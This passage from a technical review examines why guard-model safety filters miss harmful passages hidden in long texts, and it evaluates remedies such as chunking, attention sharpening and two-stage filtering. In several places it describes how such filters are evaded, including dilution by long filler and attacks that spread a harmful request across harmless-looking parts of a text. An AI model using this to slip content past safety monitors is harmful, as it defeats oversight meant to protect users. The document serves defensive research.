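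The test requires knowing where the harmful passage is, so an operator can't use it as it stands. Chen and colleagues developed a version for real inputs that sharpens attention in the same heads.

### What fine-tuning changed

If short training examples cause the misses, fine-tuning should have changed how guard models attend to long texts. Chen and colleagues looked for such a change by comparing each guard model with its base model, the general model that its developers fine-tuned.

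Ranking the heads by attention to the harmful passage gave a similar order in the guard models and the base models, with rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.96 at 32,768 words. The guard models' best heads gave the passage 1.8 to 5.3 times as much attention as the base models' best heads. The team concludes that fine-tuning strengthens heads that already pick out relevant text and doesn't create new ones.

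That describes the overall ranking well, but the top of the ranking changed more than the conclusion implies. The overlap between the two sets of top heads (shared heads divided by all heads in either set) was only 0.09 to 0.47. If the sets are equal in size, 17% to 63% of the top heads were the same. Fine-tuning seems to have promoted some heads that were less prominent in the base model. The six comparisons also involve only three base models.

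At 256 words, the top 5% of heads accounted for up to 8 points more of the attention to the passage in the guard models than in their base models, except in Qwen3Guard, where they accounted for slightly less. At 32,768 words, they accounted for 8 to 20 points more in every guard model. If the guard models trained mostly on short texts, as the public data suggests, what they learned about finding harmful passages carried over to much longer texts. This counts against the simplest version of the causal claim, that short examples teach a filter something that works only on short texts.

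However, attention in individual heads fell faster with length in five of the six guard models than in their base models. This could be a result of training on short examples, or attention may have fallen faster only because it started higher in the guard models.

A developer could decide between these readings by training one copy of a model on short examples and another on long ones, then measuring attention in both. If the model trained on long examples kept more attention on the passage at 32,768 words and caught more of the harmful texts, training length would be a cause of the dilution. If attention fell equally in both models, the cause would more likely be the way attention works. Chen and colleagues didn't vary the training length. They also compared the base models only on attention, so we don't know whether those models would have detected the harm.

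Drift is also untested in these six models, because the team measured where attention went and not how the activations changed. One hint that drift could matter is that the team had to stretch the position encoding in the base models of PolyGuard and YuFeng-XGuard to keep them from breaking down on the longest texts.

All of these measurements depend on someone marking which words are harmful, so they don't cover harm that is spread over a whole conversation.

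## Reducing the gap and what each remedy costs

An operator can often reduce misses on long texts without retraining the filter, by changing how much it reads at once. Most remedies also increase false alarms or computation, so higher recall alone doesn't show that a remedy is worth using.

### Splitting a long text into pieces

Chunking means splitting a long text into pieces and filtering each piece separately. It works with any filter, including one whose weights the operator can't see.

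1. Choose a piece length of $W$ words and an overlap between neighbouring pieces. Each piece then starts $S$ words after the previous one, where $S$ is $W$ minus the overlap.
2. Cut the text into pieces until the last one reaches the end.
3. Run the filter on each piece with its usual instructions.
4. Flag the whole text if the filter flags any piece. If the filter gives scores, this means comparing the highest score with the threshold.
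5. Apply one fixed rule to pieces with unreadable verdicts.

A text of $L$ words, where $L$ is greater than $W$, produces

$$N = \left\lceil \frac{L - W}{S} \right\rceil + 1$$

pieces, with the fraction rounded up. A 32,768-word text makes 128 pieces of 256 words without overlap, or 255 if neighbouring pieces overlap by half.

Chunking reverses dilution, because a harmful passage makes up far more of a short piece than of the whole text. But if 256-word pieces don't overlap, the boundaries between them cut through about 15% of 40-word passages. An overlap of 40 words ensures that at least one piece contains the whole passage.

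*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from Astroware AI, describes a version of chunking with overlapping pieces. In its example, a 10,000-token input needs four passes with 4,096-token pieces that overlap by half. But the company trained its filter on inputs of at most 1,200 tokens, so pieces that long could bring back the problem chunking is meant to solve. With 1,200-token pieces and the same half overlap, the input would need 16 passes. The report's benchmark scores come from test sets of mostly short prompts, so they don't measure how well the overlapping pieces work.

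Chen and colleagues tested six filters on texts split into chunks that didn't overlap. For 32,768-word texts, using 256-word chunks raised average F1 from 40.2% to 78.1%. Chunking didn't help with 256-word texts.

### How false alarms add up

Each piece is another chance for a false alarm. If a filter wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless pieces, and its errors on different pieces are independent, the share of harmless texts that it flags is

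$$F = 1 - (1 - f)^N$$

If the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces, a harmless text split into 128 pieces has about a 72% chance of being flagged ($1 - 0.99^{128}$). To keep that chance at 5%, the filter could flag only 0.04% of harmless pieces, or one in 2,500.

Real errors aren't independent. A filter that wrongly flags one page of a toxicology manual will probably flag the next page too, and two false alarms in one document count as only one wrongly flagged document. If a filter's errors all fell in the same few documents, the false-alarm rate for whole documents could stay close to 1%.

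The table compares the average false alarm rate that Chen and colleagues measured using 256-word pieces with the rate the one-piece result would predict if false alarms on different pieces were independent.

| Words in text | Pieces | Measured | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1 | 14.2% | 14.2% |
| 1,024 | 4 | 20.8% | 46% |
| 4,096 | 16 | 27.8% | 91% |
| 16,384 | 64 | 39.1% | Over 99% |
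| 32,768 | 128 | 45.4% | Over 99% |

Part of the difference comes from how the team built the texts. In the shortest ones, a passage labelled harmless fills a sizeable part of the text, and some of the source datasets include such passages because they sound dangerous. In a 32,768-word text, that passage fills only one or two pieces and the rest are encyclopedia filler. If the filter flags the piece with the passage 14.2% of the time and each filler piece independently at some lower rate, that lower rate would have to be 2.6% to match the four-piece result but 0.36% to match the 128-piece result. Differences between the six filters could explain some of this mismatch, as could errors that tend to occur together within a text.

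These results are also optimistic because filters had already screened the filler. With an operator's contracts, medical records or news archives, false alarms would probably rise faster as the number of pieces grows.

Longer pieces cause fewer false alarms. At 32,768 words, 64-word pieces led to false alarms on 75.5% of harmless texts, compared with 34.9% for 512-word pieces. F1 hardly differed, at 76.1% and 77.5% respectively, so the longer pieces are the better choice for most operators.

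If a filter gives scores, the operator can also use whole documents to set the threshold. The operator splits a few hundred harmless long documents into pieces, records the highest piece score in each document, and picks the threshold that 5% of those scores exceed. This works even if errors on different pieces are related, but with the higher threshold the filter will miss some harmful texts.

Another option is to flag a prompt only when at least two of its pieces are flagged. With 128 independent pieces and a 1% error rate on each, this lowers the false alarm rate from 72% to 37%, but it misses harm that only one piece contains. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* tests a softer version that averages the two highest scores. On long prompts, averaging gave an AUROC of 0.828, compared with 0.815 for the single highest score, a difference small enough to be noise.

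### Sharpening attention

Attention sharpening leaves the text whole and changes the filter's internal calculations. Chen and colleagues apply it to the attention heads that best pick out harmful passages. In those heads, they divide every attention score by a number $\tau$ below 1 before converting the scores into weights:

$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{s_k/\tau}}$$

Here $s_j$ is the head's score for token $j$ and $a_j$ is that token's share of the attention. If a head scores each of 50 harmful tokens 2 points above each of 40,000 filler tokens, the harmful passage gets about 0.9% of the attention. With $\tau = 0.5$, the gap doubles to 4 points and the passage gets about 6.4%.

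Sharpening attention doesn't require anyone to mark the harmful passage, but the selected heads must already score that passage above the filler. If a head scores something else higher, sharpening moves attention there instead. The method also requires access to the model's internals, so operators can't apply it to filters they can only use through a vendor's service.

Sharpening helped less than chunking on the longest texts. At 32,768 words, the best of 12 sharpening settings raised average F1 from 40.2% to 56.2%, compared with 78.1% for chunking. At 256 words, sharpening raised F1 from 82.7% to 84.3%.

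### Choosing the setting by length

The best setting varies with length, so Chen and colleagues built a routing table for each filter. They divided their benchmark into 16 groups by length (eight lengths) and type of text (prompt or response). For each group, they recorded the setting with the highest F1, which could be "no change".

In use, the filter first checks the whole text as usual. If it flags the text, the process stops. Otherwise, the system looks up the setting for that length and type of text and runs the filter again with that setting.

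The table below shows F1 on the part of the benchmark that the team held back for testing. The last two columns give the average change, in points, across five test sets. Two of those sets contain only attacks, so the team measured recall on them instead of F1.

| Filter | F1, unchanged | F1, chunking | F1, sharpening | Average change, chunking | Average change, sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
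| NemotronGuardV2 | 48.4% | 79.6% | 75.0% | +40.0 | +28.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 50.0% | 77.4% | 63.5% | +26.4 | +11.5 |
| NemotronGuardV3 | 53.8% | 82.8% | 75.6% | +40.0 | +26.8 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 75.9% | 84.4% | 79.0% | +22.7 | +6.2 |
| Qwen3Guard, strict | 80.3% | 85.2% | 83.3% | +1.8 | +1.6 |
| PolyGuard | 80.8% | 82.8% | 82.1% | −0.1 | +1.3 |
| Average | 64.9% | 82.0% | 76.4% | +21.8 | +12.6 |

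Chunking helped the weakest filters most, narrowing the gap between the best and worst from 32 points to 8. Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard gained almost nothing on average because they already did well on most test sets. Qwen3Guard's scores on the two sets of long responses didn't change with chunking, which suggests its routing table selected "no change" for responses.

Most of the gain came from chunking. Chunking with a single fixed piece size raised the average over the five test sets from 61.8% to 82.2%, and full routing raised it only to 83.6%. An operator who wants a simple system can skip the routing table and lose 1.4 percentage points on that average.

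The F1 gains also depend on what share of the texts is harmful. On the team's own benchmark, the false alarm rate rose from 16.9% to 29.4% with routed chunking and to 21.9% with routed sharpening. F1 still rose because 58% of the texts are harmful. The published F1 and precision imply that chunking raised average recall from roughly 54% to 84%.

If only 100 of an operator's 10,000 long texts were harmful, routed chunking with the same error rates would catch about 30 more harmful texts and wrongly flag about 1,240 more harmless ones. F1 would fall from 5.9% to 5.4%. An operator with mostly harmless traffic should therefore choose the settings with the highest recall at an acceptable false alarm rate, not the highest F1.

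Chunking appears to work better on long responses. On one set, it raised F1 from 53.6% to 76.0% while false alarms fell from 24.9% to 23.7%. But chunking keeps every original flag and can only add new ones, so it shouldn't be able to reduce false alarms. The drop likely comes from unreadable outputs, which the team counts as false alarms when the text is harmless. A second run can replace these with readable verdicts.

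Some of the gain from chunking comes from fixing the output format rather than detecting more harm. This is clearest with YuFeng-XGuard. Long attack prompts had made most of its outputs unreadable, and chunking raised its recall on those prompts from 10.6% to 100%.

Both methods also worked with other kinds of filler. When the passage was surrounded by conversations, chunking raised average F1 from 47% to 71%, and sharpening raised it to 59%. The gains were smaller with code and Chinese text.

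### Harm spread over several pieces

Chunking is best suited to harmful content that fits in one piece. In the conversation about moving house, every message would pass on its own, so a filter that reads the messages in separate pieces may find nothing to flag. Chunking could therefore miss a conversation that the filter would have flagged if it had read the whole text. The routing procedure avoids this problem by running the filter on the whole text first, but it doesn't help with conversations that the filter misses even when it reads them whole.

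People have used this weakness to get past filters. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports successful attacks that spread a harmful request across harmless-looking parts of a longer text.

Anthropic developed a filter that reads the model's response together with the prompt, because harm that is hard to see in the prompt often becomes clear once the model starts to answer. In tests with paid attackers, Anthropic's older pair of filters, which read prompts and responses separately, had 13 serious failures in 695,000 attempts. The new filter had 2 in 226,000, about half the rate, and cost 50% more to run. With so few failures, a difference at least this favourable to the new filter would occur by chance about one time in four if the two systems were equally good.

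Summarizing the text and filtering the summary would also bring its distant parts together, but *HaloGuard 1.0* warns that the summary could leave out the detail that matters.

A third possibility is to attach the same important part, such as the user's final question, to every piece. The kNNGuard audit tried this when checking answers against retrieved documents, and its encoder did no better than guessing. This is only weak evidence against the idea, because the encoder couldn't do the task on short inputs either.

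### Changing the training data

Training on long examples can fix failures that splitting the text can't, but it can be expensive, as it was for the Gemini probes. Filters that compare prompts with stored examples can instead switch to longer examples for long prompts without adding delay.

The harmful and harmless examples should have similar lengths, so that the filter doesn't learn to judge texts by their length.

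To catch subtle harm, a filter needs training data in which intent is a better guide to harm than vocabulary. HaloGuard's training data includes a harmless counterpart for each harmful subcategory, with the same topic and alarming words but a different user intent. Related prompts stay together when the data is split, so the filter is never trained on one half of a pair and tested on the other.

Their smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, averaged an F1 of 90.9% on seven public test sets, compared with 87.0% for the best of the other filters. This is a good result for a small model, but showing that the pairs caused it would require training the same model without them. The examples in the test sets also aren't graded by how obvious the harm is.

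Developers often add missed prompts to the next round of training. They should check the labels first, because training on harmless prompts labeled as harmful would teach the filter to flag harmless requests. When HaloGuard's team reviewed a sample of its filter's errors, it concluded that 77% of the apparent misses were harmless prompts with the wrong label, such as a request for a joke about men. The team was judging its own filter by its own policy, so the true share could be lower.

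### A cheap filter followed by a stronger one

Running a large model on every input is expensive, and most inputs are harmless. In two-stage filtering, a cheap filter reads everything and sends only suspicious inputs to a stronger one. The average cost per input is

$$C = c_1 + e\,c_2$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the costs of the two filters and $e$ is the share of inputs that the first one sends on.

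In an early version of Anthropic's system, the first filter used about a third as much compute as the second and sent it about 10% of traffic. If the second filter uses 1 unit of compute per input, the average is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, and the first filter accounts for 77% of it. The first filter was therefore the better place to save compute, and Anthropic replaced it with a probe that uses almost none and sent 5.5% of traffic to the second filter. This lowers the average to about 0.055 units, consistent with the eightfold saving that *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports.

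The final system used about a fortieth of the compute needed to run a single large filter on everything. During a month-long trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of requests as ones to refuse. The system screens only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so a filter for general harm would probably flag more.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes a slightly different design, in which the probe classifies clear cases as harmful or harmless and sends only the uncertain ones to a language model. Sending 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower combined error score than using either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error overlap. Sending many more cases raised the error again, because Flash replaced some of the probe's correct answers with wrong ones.

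A wider uncertain range costs more but misses fewer harmful prompts. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) gives an example with a threshold of 0.15, where a margin of 0.05 sends on prompts scoring from 0.10 to 0.20 and a margin of 0.15 sends on those scoring from 0 to 0.30.

This matters for long texts, because the stronger filter can't catch a harmful prompt that the first filter doesn't send to it. Suppose the stronger filter catches 90% of the harmful prompts it receives. If the first filter sends on 90% of short harmful prompts but only 30% of long ones, the whole system catches 81% of the short ones and 27% of the long ones. A range chosen on short prompts can cause this problem. If dilution lowers a harmful prompt's score from 0.18 to 0.04, the score falls outside the narrow range given above.

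One solution is to send every input above a certain length to the second filter, whatever its score. This can take a lot of computation even when few inputs are long. If only 5% of inputs exceed that length but they contain half of all the words, the second filter has to process at least half of the text.

The extra computation needed for chunking and sharpening is more predictable. For the longest texts, routed chunking processed 2.9 times as many tokens as a single run, and routed sharpening 1.8 times as many, including the first run on the whole text. Chunking uses more tokens because every piece needs its own copy of the filter's instructions. The delay need not grow in proportion, because an operator with spare computing capacity can run many pieces at once. HaloGuard's developers intend their overlapping pieces mainly for checks that run in the background, which avoid delaying the user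 but may detect harm only after the model has answered.

### Which remedies researchers have tested on subtle harm

Chen and colleagues didn't separate explicit from subtle harm, so their results don't show whether chunking or sharpening helps with subtle requests. Splitting a text could restore a filter's recall on an indirect request to its level on short prompts, but Karne's test of short requests showed that this level may be low.

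The Gemini study provides the closest evidence, through its gradual conversations and its attack requests rewritten as stories. The last column shows false alarms on conversations about security that stay harmless.

| Filter | Recall, gradual conversations | Recall, stories | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, highest average in a short window | 74% | 58% | 11% |
| Probe, highest scores at single tokens | 78% | 77% | 11% |
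| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 79% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 66% | 13% |

Flash caught the most, which supports using a stronger model for the second check. But Pro, which is more expensive, caught fewer, so an operator can't assume that a larger model will detect more. The false alarm rates are uncertain because they may come from only about 61 conversations, and in a set that size 20% and 11% differ by five cases. The conversations also become openly malicious by the end, which makes them easier to catch than conversations in which the user never states the aim.

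A filter that writes out its reasoning is another candidate for the second stage, since gpt-oss-safeguard caught the most indirect requests in Karne's test.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

The operator should find the cause before choosing a remedy, and then use new texts to repeat the test that revealed the problem. Every retest needs harmless texts of the same length as the harmful ones, so that a rise in false alarms isn't mistaken for better detection.

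| Diagnosed cause | Remedy to try first | Main cost | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The passage lies outside the filter's window | Chunking with overlap, with pieces that fit in the window | More runs and more false alarms | Place the passage at five positions, including across a boundary |
| The filter reads the passage but dilution weakens its effect | Chunking, or sharpening if the operator can change the model | 1.8 to 2.9 times the tokens in one study, and more false alarms | Compare recall with and without filler at the same false alarm rate |
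| Scores shift with length but the passage keeps its effect | A separate threshold for each length bin | Enough checked harmless texts in each bin | Measure both error rates on texts not used to set the thresholds |
| Activations shift with length and the passage loses its effect | Long training or reference examples | New data, and up to 22 times the training cost in one study | Compare with the same filter trained on short examples, using new filler |
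| The filter gives unreadable verdicts on long texts | Shorter inputs, and a fixed rule for verdicts that remain unreadable | More runs, or more blocked harmless texts | Count unreadable verdicts by length and label |
| The filter treats length as a sign of harm or safety | Retraining with similar lengths in both groups | Discarded or newly written examples | Test long harmful with short harmless texts, then the reverse |
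| The filter misses subtle harm in a single passage | A stronger second filter, then paired training prompts | More computing, or new labelled data | Compare direct and indirect versions of equal length, including harmless ones |
| The harm appears only when distant parts are read together | A stronger model that reads the whole conversation, including the response | The highest cost per input | Use conversations that annotators find harmful only as a whole |
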